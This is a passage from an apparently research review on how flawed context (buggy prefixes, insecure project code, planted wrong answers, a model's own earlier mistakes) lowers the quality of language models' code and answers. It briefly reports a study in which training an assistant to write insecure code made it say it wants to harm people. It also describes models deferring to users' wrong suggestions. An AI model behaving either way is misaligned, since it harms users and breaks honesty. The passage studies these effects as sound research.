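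The order of the examples shouldn't matter to the predictor in the worked example either. But when Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four examples, their small network's accuracy varied by 10 to 40%, and GPT-3 is also sensitive to order. Real models also fail to write consistently as one author. In one generated text that Andreas prints, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them.

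It seems best to treat the formula as describing what training pushes a model towards, rather than a calculation the model performs exactly. Quality matching only requires that bad code in the context raises the probability the model gives to more bad code.

"Author" is also a simplification. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that simulating one writer at a time would be enough for a capable model, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They think such a model has to represent the wider world, including how the text was collected. For code, this might include whether a colleague reviewed the file, or whether it comes from a set of exercises in finding bugs. The formula still works if *a* stands for any process that could have produced the text. But the same three bugs could then point to a careless programmer or a careful teacher, who would make different kinds of mistakes.

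### Other explanations

A model could follow poor code in its prompt with more poor code for other reasons, and more than one may apply in the same experiment. Distinguishing them matters because they require different remedies.

A model might copy local patterns from the context without inferring anything about the author. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had language models classify text after examples with consistently wrong labels. After 40 such examples, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 correctly labeled ones. The researchers traced part of this drop to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These heads attended to the wrong labels on similar examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five of these heads reduced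 the accuracy gap by an average of 39% over 14 datasets and hardly affected accuracy after correct examples.

A wrong label is easier to copy than a bug, because the same word can serve as the next answer. If copying explains buggy code, the new bugs should resemble the old ones and appear where the new code resembles the old code. For example, three loops with off-by-one errors in the prompt should do little harm to a function that has no loop. Author inference predicts that the function will still be worse, perhaps because of a different kind of mistake. It also predicts an effect from cues with no code to copy, such as the name of a notoriously careless programmer. Copying might still be part of how a network approximates this inference, so finding attention heads that copy doesn't rule out the Bayesian account.

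Chen and colleagues worried that unusual input might confuse Codex. Confusion should produce errors with no particular pattern, whereas a model that infers the author should make the kinds of errors that the apparent author would make. Halawi and colleagues tested this on tasks with more than two labels. As they added wrong examples, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied, and after 40 examples its score on this measure had doubled.

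The number of examples could help distinguish confusion from author inference in code as well. The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained sometimes did better with no examples than with a few, then recovered when given more. They suspect that the unfamiliar format was distracting at first. Such confusion should ease as the model sees more examples, but if the model is inferring the author, more buggy functions should raise its bug rate until it levels off.

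A bug in the unfinished function itself makes the task harder, even for an expert who can't edit the opening, because the code has no easy correct continuation. If this were the only cause of the damage, the damage should disappear when the bug is moved to a finished function that the new code doesn't use, and mostly disappear when the model may rewrite the opening. If author inference contributes, some damage should remain in both cases, because the bug is still evidence about the author. An awkward prefix can't account for the Codex result, where the bugs were in separate functions.

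**Deference to the user.** An assistant might notice that a file is bad and match it anyway because it assumes the user wants consistent style, minimal changes or even a broken function for use in a lesson. If this explains the effect, it should be weak or absent in the base model and appear with post-training. It should also disappear when the user says plainly that they inherited the file and want no more bugs. For the predictor in the worked example, that statement would be one more clue and would change its predictions little.

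Assistants may also infer something about their own character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They point out that training an assistant to write insecure code can make it say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm people. In their view, someone who slips security flaws into code is unlikely to be a competent and ethical assistant, so the training shifts the model towards other characters. The same training doesn't have this effect when the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Copying can't easily explain this pattern, although the evidence comes from further training rather than prompting.

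If an assistant works this way, bugs in its own earlier answers should lower the quality of its later code more than the same bugs in a file the user pasted in, because its earlier answers are evidence about the Assistant. If it were instead deferring to the user, the user's file should have the larger effect, because it is a better guide to what the user wants.

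## Bugs and security flaws in the surrounding code

In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in finished functions that the new code didn't have to use. But programmers often make a mistake halfway through a function and let a model finish it, or ask for new code in a project whose older files have security flaws. Models do worse in both situations, but quality matching is only one possible reason.

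### Finishing a function that already has a bug

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* tested five open code models from 2022 on unfinished programs containing a mistake.

The researchers built two test sets. For buggy-HumanEval, they took the reference solutions to HumanEval problems and swapped one operator for its opposite, such as `+` for `-` or `!=` for `==`. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it failed a test. They then cut the program off after the altered line, or after any later line except the last, and had the model write the rest. This gave 1,896 items from 107 problems. One problem supplied 180 of them, so they averaged the results within each problem before averaging across problems.

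The mistakes in buggy-FixEval come from real submissions to programming contest sites. The researchers looked for users who had submitted a wrong program and later a correct one. They took the first half of each program and kept the pair if the halves differed by fewer than 20 characters, which made it likely that the difference was a bug fix and not a rewrite. After checking by hand, they had 292 pairs. In one pair, the program has to form plurals in a made-up language, but the wrong version has `s` where it needs `"s"`, so it compares the word's last letter with the whole word instead of with the letter s.

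The table gives pass@1 for two sizes of CodeGen, a model from Salesforce:

| | 2B, swapped operators | 2B, real mistakes | 16B, swapped operators | 16B, real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prefix | 54.9% | 37.8% | 68.9% | 49.4% |
| Buggy prefix | 3.1% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Partial code removed | 9.3% | 8.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Suspect line rewritten first | 24.9% | 7.2% | 24.3% | 9.7% |
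| Finished program repaired | 23.6% | 4.7% | 24.1% | 7.7% |

After a buggy prefix, both models did worse than when they had no partial code at all.

The last three rows show attempted remedies. The simplest is to delete the partial code so that the model starts from the problem description, but this also loses whatever was useful in the code.

Another remedy is to find the line most likely to contain the bug and have a second model rewrite it before the first one continues. To find the line, the researchers compared the probability a model gave each token with that of the most likely token in the same position. In one example, where `==` had replaced the original `!=`, the model gave `==` a probability of 1% and `!=` 95%, so the line stood out. The method picked the right line about 82% of the time for swapped operators, but only 53% for real mistakes.

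The remaining remedy is to let the model finish the buggy program and then give the result to a separate model trained to repair bugs. The repair model had learned to fix wrong operators, among other things, so it was unusually well suited to fixing the swapped operators.

None of these came close to the clean score. For real mistakes, neither kind of repair beat deleting the partial code. The repairs also damaged bug-free code. Rewriting a suspect line in a clean prefix lowered CodeGen-2B's score from 54.9% to 49.6%, and repairing the finished program lowered it to 27.7%. A higher threshold for suspecting a bug reduced the damage on the contest programs, but a tool would still have to guess whether the programmer had made a mistake.

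### A prefix that has to be undone

A fall from 54.9% to 3.1% looks like quality matching on a huge scale, but most of it probably isn't. Here is one of the buggy prefixes, slightly shortened. The function should check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for idx, elem in enumerate(numbers):
        for idx2, elem2 in enumerate(numbers):
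            if idx == idx2:
```

The last line should have `!=`. The usual continuation returns `True` if the distance between the two numbers is below the threshold. This is correct after the clean prefix, but after the buggy one it compares each number only with itself.

An expert who wasn't allowed to change the existing lines would have to notice the reversal and write `continue`, so that the function skips these cases and makes the real comparison further down. CodeGen-2B sometimes did this. But in 25 of the 292 contest pairs, no continuation can correct the buggy half, because it is bound to print a wrong answer for some input.

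In about 90% of the cases where CodeGen-2B succeeded after the clean prefix and failed after the buggy one, its most common continuation was the same for both. The researchers also attached the continuations it had written after buggy prefixes to the clean prefixes. For swapped operators, 40.8% of the resulting programs passed.

When the researchers corrected the operator and left the model's own code unchanged, CodeGen-2B regained about 38 of the 52 points it had lost. Quality matching can explain at most the remaining 14 or so. Some of those may instead come from continuations that compensated for the bug, which would be wrong once the operator was corrected.

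If anything, the model reacted too little to the swapped operators. Its predictions mostly stayed the same, whereas quality matching requires them to change in response to a flaw.

For the contest programs, by contrast, attaching the continuations to clean prefixes raised the score only from 4.3% to 4.6%, although continuations written for the clean prefixes passed 37.8% of the time. The model must therefore have written something different after real mistakes. It may have written worse code, but a real correction can also change what the rest of the program has to do, and then a continuation written for one version won't suit the other. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

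### Lines that programmers got wrong before

Code models also reproduce known bugs when nothing is wrong with the context. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues studied 16,899 bugs from Java projects that programmers had fixed by changing a single statement. They gave each model the code before the statement and checked whether it wrote the original bug or the later fix. The larger of two Codex models wrote the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. In the other 10,180 cases it wrote something else, which was usually wrong too.

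The ratio of two bugs to one fix is less alarming than it sounds, because the dataset contains only places where a programmer had already made a mistake, presumably one that is easy to make. The buggy version had also often been public for a long time, so training may have included more copies of it. The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted for a median of 265 later changes to the code, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix.

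Jesse and colleagues changed the ratio of bugs to fixes by using another model to generate a comment describing the next statement and adding it to the prompt. With a comment based on the fixed statement, Codex wrote 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes. This more than doubled the number of fixes, but the comment had already revealed part of the answer.

The results for comments based on the *buggy* statement are more informative. With these comments, Codex wrote about 6,070 bugs and 3,880 fixes, so the ratio of bugs to fixes still fell, from 1.96 to 1.56. The researchers suspect that comments of any kind steer Codex towards the more reliable, well-commented part of its training data, which would be quality matching in a useful direction. However, misleading comments made the ratio worse for all seven other models, which were from the CodeGen and PolyCoder families. The rise in both bugs and fixes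 also suggests a simpler explanation for much of the effect, which is that comments indicate what the next statement is about.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test on 546 bugs from well-known Java projects. They compared the text of the next line each model wrote with the buggy and fixed versions, since a single line can't run by itself. GPT-4o reproduced the bug word for word 152 times and the fix 151 times. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, wrote 178 lines that matched or resembled the bug and 192 that matched or resembled the fix.

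Memorization probably explains part of this. Of the 184 lines from GPT-4o that were closer to the bug, 152 were exact copies of it. On a newer set of bugs, from programs written between October 2021 and September 2023, only 117 of 567 were. Exact copies of the *correct* line also became rarer, as expected if the model had seen the older projects in training.

Neither study compares a good context with a bad one, so neither can measure whether a model matches the quality of its prompt. But they do show why the comparison is necessary, since a model that writes a bug in a messy file might have written the same bug in a tidy one.

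### A flawed function above the task

Jones and Steinhardt, in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, also put the flaw in a separate function, but one closely related to the task. They borrowed the idea from anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just heard.

The flawed function in the prompt had the same header as the HumanEval problem and began with the first few lines of the correct solution, but then went wrong, for example by looping over the inputs and printing them. The real problem came next, with the same correct opening lines. The model could ignore the flawed function completely because the lines it had to continue were correct.

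Codex and CodeGen both solved fewer problems when the prompt included the flawed function. When the prompt also included at least one line of the correct solution, 32% to 61% of Codex's answers contained the irrelevant loop, depending on how many of those lines were included. Some of these answers copied the whole flawed function. In others, Codex worked the loop into a different solution, and 3% to 11% of all Codex's answers were correct programs that used the loop.

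In another experiment, the function above was unrelated to the task, and its body was a single line such as `pass`, `return False` or `print("Hello world!")`. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. On average, it repeated the line word for word in 81% of its answers.

This looks more like copying than inferring that the author is careless. A careless programmer would make various mistakes, but Codex mostly repeated the line it had just seen. `pass` also isn't really a mistake, since programmers use it as a placeholder for unwritten code. A file that starts with one placeholder may well continue with another, so copying can also be good prediction. A large drop after bad code therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the code as bad.

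### Security flaws elsewhere in a project

Recent coding tools gather code from across a project before writing, so old flaws can reach the model from files the programmer never opened. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects security using CASE-Bench, a benchmark of 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects, covering seven programming languages.

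Each task used the project as it was just before its developers fixed a vulnerability, with the lines that the fix would change removed, typically about ten. The model had to write those lines again. It received the rest of the file, a description of what the code should do and, in most conditions, some other code from the project, but no indication that the task had to do with security.

The researchers then built the project and tested whether the new code worked. If it did, they ran a working exploit for the original vulnerability against it. They called the code secure if the exploit failed, and correct but exploitable if the exploit succeeded.

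Running exploits against the code measures security much better than scanning it for suspicious patterns. Standard analysis tools gave a different result from the exploit on 36.8% of the working programs. Code that refuses every request can't count as secure, because it fails the tests. A program that counts as secure may still have other vulnerabilities, because each exploit checks for only one.

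Six models, including GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.5, each attempted every task three times. Given only the unfinished file, the models wrote working code 56.9% of the time, but only 12.6% of their programs were secure. More than three quarters of the working programs were exploitable.

The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, when the researchers added something to the unfinished file:

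| Added to the file | Working | Secure | Working but exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code chosen by the best ordinary search method | +6.9 | +3.7 | +3.2 |
| As much of the project as fits in 128,000 tokens | +4.0 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| A general reminder about security | −1.8 | +1.3 | −3.1 |
| Security code from an unrelated project | −0.7 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| The relevant safeguards, chosen by experts | +5.4 | +12.2 | −6.8 |

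"Best" in the first row means best for security among eleven methods that coding tools use or researchers have proposed for finding helpful code. None of them made a statistically significant difference to security. The reminder did little, and some programs written after it rejected legitimate input.

A safeguard is code in the project that defines or enforces a security rule, such as a list of permissions or a function that validates input. For every task, experts marked the safeguards and the code that the untrusted data passes through. Giving the models exactly this code nearly doubled the share of secure programs, from 12.6% to 24.8%, but about three quarters of the programs still weren't secure.

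Yu and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, using three of the six models. In 74 of the tasks, the project contained other code that handled the same kind of input without the necessary check. They added one such insecure example to the context that the experts had chosen. The share of working but exploitable programs rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context still contained the safeguard, compared with 0.6 points when they added irrelevant code of the same length in the same position. Adding the insecure example to the context from the best ordinary search method raised the share by 4.8 points.

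The control rules out mere distraction by the extra text as the explanation. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the end of the context made little difference either, at most 0.9 points. But the 6.3-point increase may include programs that would otherwise have failed the tests, because an insecure example can still show a model how to do the job and so turn a broken program into a working but exploitable one. The result also comes from the exploratory part of the study and amounts to about 42 extra exploitable programs out of 666 (74 tasks, three models and three runs).

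### Bad examples and missing information

Removing a safeguard from the experts' context also made the code less secure. The cost depended on what the researchers took out:

- 8.1 points for a safe library function
- 6.7 points for code that validates input
- 5.2 points for the rule about what is allowed
- 3.9 points for what the code may assume about its callers

The losses were almost the same when irrelevant code of equal length filled the gap. Of the lost programs, 56% to 62% still worked but were exploitable. The rest stopped working, so the safeguards had also helped the models write working code.

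These losses come from information missing from the context, not from quality matching. Suppose a hospital's software lets only certain staff change patient records, and a file that the model hasn't seen defines who they are. Even an expert programmer couldn't apply that rule without knowing about it, so the remedy is to find the missing rule.

One similar task comes from OpenEMR, a medical records program in which any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. The right permission check appeared in only one other file. Similar pages in the program had no check, and the unfinished file contained a misleading one.

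None of the 18 programs written from that file alone was secure. Methods that search for similar code mostly found the unchecked pages, and no ordinary method produced more than three secure programs out of 18. With the context chosen by the experts, which included the right check, 12 were secure. Four of the other six ran the check only after processing the request.

The researchers sorted the exploitable programs from all the tasks by what seemed to have gone wrong. With ordinary search methods, 46% lacked a safeguard they needed from elsewhere in the project, and 20% closely resembled an insecure example in the context. Some programs could fall into both groups. The labels show only correlation, and manual checks found the imitation label correct only 72% of the time. Still, missing information seems to be a much more common problem than imitation.

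When two security-focused methods chose the context, both figures fell, to 29% and 9%. But failures in which the model had seen a safeguard and then ignored it or used it wrongly rose from 10.7 to 21.3 per 100 programs. Missing information can't explain these failures. The models may have been matching the quality of their prompts, or they may not have understood how to apply the safeguards.

The amount of surrounding code matters mainly because other things change with it. One method that searches for similar code produced secure programs 16.6% of the time when it could retrieve 8,000 tokens, but 14.6% of the time when it could retrieve 32,000. As the limit rose, the share of contexts with an insecure example grew from 41% to 90%. Safeguards also became less prominent, so the insecure examples may not be the only cause of the drop in security.

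Similar code can also help. In one task, a program that reads GIF images needs to reject any with a width or height of zero. Four of the search methods gave GPT-5.4 contexts without such a check, and it left the check out every time. Another method found code that reads a different image format and includes the check, and GPT-5.4 copied the check every time.

The researchers also tested coding agents, which search the project themselves. The agents came across the relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of their attempts. Where the project had an insecure example, they came across it in 43% to 51% of attempts. Only 9% of their searches mentioned anything to do with security.

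When an agent saw an insecure example, 61.6% of the programs worked but were exploitable, compared with 48.4% when it didn't. This is weaker evidence than the insertion test because the agents came across the examples on their own, and they may see more insecure code in projects where the task is harder to do safely.

The insertion test is good evidence that current models imitate bad code even when better information is available, but it doesn't show that they infer a careless author and become less careful in general. Each insecure example did nearly the same job as the missing code and had the same flaw, so a model could reproduce the flaw by using the example as a template. Some models may also have followed the example because post-training taught them to defer to the user. An example with an unrelated flaw would help to separate copying from a general loss of care.

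### One vulnerable example and an unrelated task

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested something close to this and found no significant effect. They took 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and a patched version of each. They showed a model one version and asked it to write a function in the same programming style for a different problem in a different domain, without copying the exact logic. They then asked a language model whether the new function had the type of vulnerability found in the unpatched version.

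Wu and colleagues found the vulnerability in 45.4% of functions written after patched code and 48.7% of those written after vulnerable code, averaged over six models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference wasn't significant for any of the six. They concluded that the models don't pick up vulnerabilities from a single example, and that patched examples don't protect against them. They report the same result with three other prompts, including one that told the model to use exactly the same coding patterns as the example.

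This result is compatible with that of Yu and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict at first. With 200 functions in each group, the difference for any one model would have to be about 10 points to be significant, so an effect of 6.3 points would usually not reach significance. All six models also did worse after the vulnerable code, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Pooling the models and treating every answer as independent gives a difference of 3.3 points, plus or minus about 4. That range includes both zero and 6.3.

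The effect appears larger in some of the other figures. For the average model, about 48 vulnerabilities appeared only after the vulnerable version and about 31 only after the patched version. Out of 200 functions, the difference would be about 8 points instead of 3.3. It isn't clear how to reconcile the two sets of figures.

The effect should also be smaller in the test by Wu and colleagues because a new function in another domain may have no natural place for the old flaw. If the example doesn't check the length of some input and the new function takes no such input, the model can't repeat the mistake. In CASE-Bench, by contrast, the insecure example handles the same input as the code that the model must write.

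The comparison groups are different too. A vulnerable function and its patched version may differ by only a line or two, so they give a model almost the same evidence about the programmer. Both come from a programmer who made the mistake, and a patch fixes one flaw without improving the rest of the function. Yu and colleagues compared an insecure example with irrelevant code, which is a bigger contrast.

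This also weakens the conclusion about patched code. Every group saw an example, so both versions could have made the models' code safer, or less safe, by about the same amount. The safeguards in CASE-Bench clearly helped, but they contained rules and functions that the task required, whereas a patched function from an unrelated domain gives at most a general impression of careful work.

Finally, a language model's judgment that code is vulnerable is less reliable evidence than a working exploit. In a separate test with functions from the same source, the six models scored between 0.61 and 0.66 at telling vulnerable from safe code, where 1 is perfect. That test used a slightly different prompt, so the scores only roughly indicate the judge's accuracy here. Random errors by a judge shrink any real difference. If the judge catches 70% of real flaws and also flags 30% of safe functions, a true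 difference of 6.3 points will appear as 2.5.

Wu and colleagues' study is the closer of the two to the original Codex experiment in design, because the flaw is in separate code that the new task doesn't depend on. However, it used one example instead of three, and assistants instead of a base model. Its result suggests that any general loss of care after one flawed example is small in these assistants, probably a few points. The risk is greater when the model needs to use the flawed code. To measure how much of that risk comes from the flaw itself, researchers could put the vulnerable version, the patched version or no example before the same CASE-Bench task, and run the exploit each time.

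## When the flawed context is the model's own earlier output

In a long task, everything a model writes becomes context for its next step, so the model can supply its own flawed context. An early mistake may make a second one more likely, and the two together may make a third more likely still. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this self-conditioning.

### Constant and rising error rates

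If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes don't affect one another, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. The number of steps it can complete half the time is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is 69 at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Long tasks therefore often fail even when earlier mistakes don't make later ones more likely.

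Now imagine a second model that also starts with an error rate of 1%, but each mistake in its context adds 2 percentage points:

| Steps | Chance of no mistakes (either model) | Average mistakes, constant rate | Average mistakes, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0 | 3.1 |

Both models have the same chance of a perfect run, because before the first mistake there are no errors to condition on. Among runs of 100 steps with at least one mistake, the first model makes 1.6 mistakes on average and the second makes 4.9. Counting perfect runs therefore can't detect self-conditioning. To detect it, researchers have to vary the earlier steps and measure accuracy on later ones.

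### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues did this with a simple task, in which the model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to make its own plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and writes only the new total. If *alarm* is worth 88 and *coach* is worth −31, the answers after those two words should be 88 and 57.

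Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models the researchers tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

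The decline could come from the errors in the context or from its length. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When none of the earlier answers are wrong, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. If accuracy is lower still when some are wrong, the errors caused the additional drop.

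Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models handled long histories better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. But size didn't reduce the effect of errors, and if anything the larger models lost more accuracy. As with Codex, this may be partly because a model with near-perfect accuracy has more room to drop.

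This result is closer to quality matching than most results on buggy code. The correct total changes every turn, so a model can't fail just by copying an old answer, and a wrong total doesn't make the next addition harder. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a likely continuation of an error-prone record, much as it would if it had inferred a careless author. A somewhat different explanation is that totals that don't follow from the words make the model less certain which rule to apply.

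The researchers also looked for the pattern in annotated failures from more realistic agent tests. They estimate that the agent kept repeating or building on its mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). Nobody reran these cases with the first mistake removed, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how common it is.

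### A counter that stays wrong

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a longer bookkeeping task, again without letting it reason first. The model received 400 records, one at a time. It had to number each record, copy its code and add two integers, or report that the code had already appeared. Serval scored these parts separately.

The model never miscounted in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval changed one of the model's answers around step 100 so that the count was 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the correct count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

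Here the error persisted, but the model still added 1 correctly each time, so Sinha and colleagues' method of scoring individual turns would count no further mistakes. An early slip can ruin the result of a long task even if the quality of the later work doesn't fall.

The model's error rate in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Serval then looked only at steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, and the rate still rose, from 0.1% to 1.3%, although the second figure is based on just five errors. Self-conditioning can't explain that increase. Codes from hundreds of steps earlier could reappear only late in the task, and by then the model had many more codes to confuse.

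Context length can also affect how carefully a model works. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that adding long input to the context made reasoning models less likely to check their own solutions. A long session that gets steadily worse is therefore weak evidence of self-conditioning unless it can be compared with an error-free session of the same length.

### Wrong answers to the same question

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put wrong answers to a problem in conversations and then had models solve that problem. In some conversations, the user suggested the wrong answer. In others, it appeared in the assistant's earlier turns, often several times, and the user just asked the question again.

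Averaged over GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy fell by 38% on spatial reasoning and 40% on coding. These are relative drops, and the averages hide large differences. The accuracies on spatial reasoning were:

| | No planted answer | Wrong answer in two earlier turns | Wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
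| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The coding figure is harder to interpret because the researchers used 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try. When success is already rare, a small loss looks large as a percentage. A fall from 20% to 12%, for example, would be a 40% relative drop. The result is weak evidence of how much a planted error would hurt on problems the model normally solves.

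Three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests after one planted mistake and 24% to 62% after five.

Most of this looks like models repeating an answer rather than working less carefully. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, the researchers checked which wrong answers seven open models chose. After five planted mistakes, 65% to 94% of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one, compared with a third if the model had picked wrong options at random. The planted answer always belonged to the question the model was answering, so this experiment, unlike the Codex experiment, can't show whether a mistake on one problem lowers the quality of work on another.

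Correct answers had a similar influence. Nam and colleagues wrote working but unusual solutions to five programming problems, including one that listed the answer for every possible input. Sonnet 4.6 never used these approaches on its own. When its earlier turns contained the unusual solution, it used the same approach in all 50 attempts on three of the problems. Since the model copies correct solutions this readily, it doesn't need to infer anything about carelessness to copy a wrong one.

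The model may also be deferring to the user. Saying "I think the correct answer is" invites it to agree, while repeating a question without complaint gives it no particular reason to change its answer.

### Conversations that start with a wrong guess

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared complete requests with the same requests revealed piece by piece, using 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average in the piecemeal conversations. Models often answered too soon, guessed the missing details and then relied too heavily on their own wrong attempts.

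Some of that drop comes from how the information arrived. A better comparison uses conversations that ended with a message repeating all the pieces. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, against 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a single message at the start. GPT-4o mini scored 66.5% against 84.4%. Both models had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered their scores by 14 to 18 points. But that conversation included the user's partial requests as well as the model's wrong attempts at the same task, so it could have hurt the final answer without making the model less careful in general.

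### Reasoning before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' written reasoning didn't refer to those answers, so the models presumably worked from the words and the dictionary, which contained no errors.

The researchers suggest two reasons for this. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may weaken the model's tendency to match its context. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn more independently.

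Telling an ordinary model to think step by step didn't have the same effect. Gemma3 models still did worse as the share of errors in their history grew. They also stopped writing out their steps when the earlier turns showed only answers, even though the instructions asked for steps. To keep them reasoning, the researchers had to leave the old reasoning in the context, where it took space and could contain mistakes.

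Telling models to verify the previous total before each new addition didn't solve the problem either. Gemma3 did better at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window and its accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Reasoning gives less protection when the context contains a failed attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models an incorrect draft solution and told them to verify it before writing their own. They chose problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Averaged over four mathematics competitions, accuracy changed as follows:

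| | No draft | One incorrect draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |

Wrong totals in the running-sum task didn't affect Qwen3 reasoning models, but failed attempts at a problem did. Unlike a wrong total, a failed proof or calculation gives the model a whole plausible route to follow. Cheng and colleagues found that models followed such routes in an arithmetic puzzle. When models saw an incorrect draft, their new solutions were closer to it in structure than solutions written without it, even when they had been told the draft was wrong.

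Reasoning also didn't help much in Laban and Hayashi's piecemeal conversations, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models. Reasoning seems to work best when a model can ignore its earlier answers and start again from reliable information.

### Trimming or correcting the history

One way to limit any harm from old mistakes is to remove them from the context. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, and Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when they kept fewer. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. Dropping turns also shortens the context, so the improvement doesn't come entirely from removing errors.

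Ordinary conversations often don't need the full history either. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) replaced each of the assistant's past replies with a one-sentence summary. For four models, including GPT-5.2, a GPT-5 judge often rated the next response as good as or better than the response with the full history. In one real conversation, a user who had received code for plotting data asked for a different plotting method. The model carried over a setting from its old reply that caused a bug, but wrote correct code when that reply was removed from the context. Deleting the user's messages too made responses much worse.

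When an agent's mistake has changed a file or database, deleting the record of the mistake doesn't undo it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value partway through a task. They edited the agent's history and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that ended up correct.

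A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised recovery to 66%, compared with 51% for an equally long note with no useful content. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value lowered recovery from 50% to 44%. The wrong value was still in place and usually counted towards the score, but nothing in the rewritten history showed the new model that it needed fixing. A history that looks competent is therefore not always better context, even for a model that tends to match its prompt.

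Serval's reminders also corrected the record without deleting anything. With irrelevant text before every message, the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs. Adding a reminder of the exact count before each message prevented this in all 20, while neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. Of the 15 runs where the researcher could test it, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The reminders came from a program that always knew the right count, and real systems often have no such program.

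### Training on planted errors

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models on questions accompanied by planted wrong answers, and compared them with models trained the same way without the planted answers. In later tests, the models trained with planted answers had 43% higher accuracy on average when the assistant's earlier turns contained mistakes, and 60% higher when the user suggested a wrong answer.

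These gains are also relative and very uneven. After three planted mistakes, the method raised Gemma 2B from 24.8% to 62.8% on social reasoning but left Qwen3-4B at about 58% on logical reasoning.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to rule out any answer that appears in the context. The trained Gemma model scored 33.8% on GPQA with three planted wrong answers, but only 14.1% without any. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model may also have had trouble with the answer format. The training brought little consistent benefit when the models had to recover from mistakes they had made themselves.

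Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error in a draft. On one mathematics competition, the training raised its accuracy after an incorrect draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had scored without a draft before the training. On the other three competitions, it gained only 2 to 7 points. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

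### Quality matching after post-training

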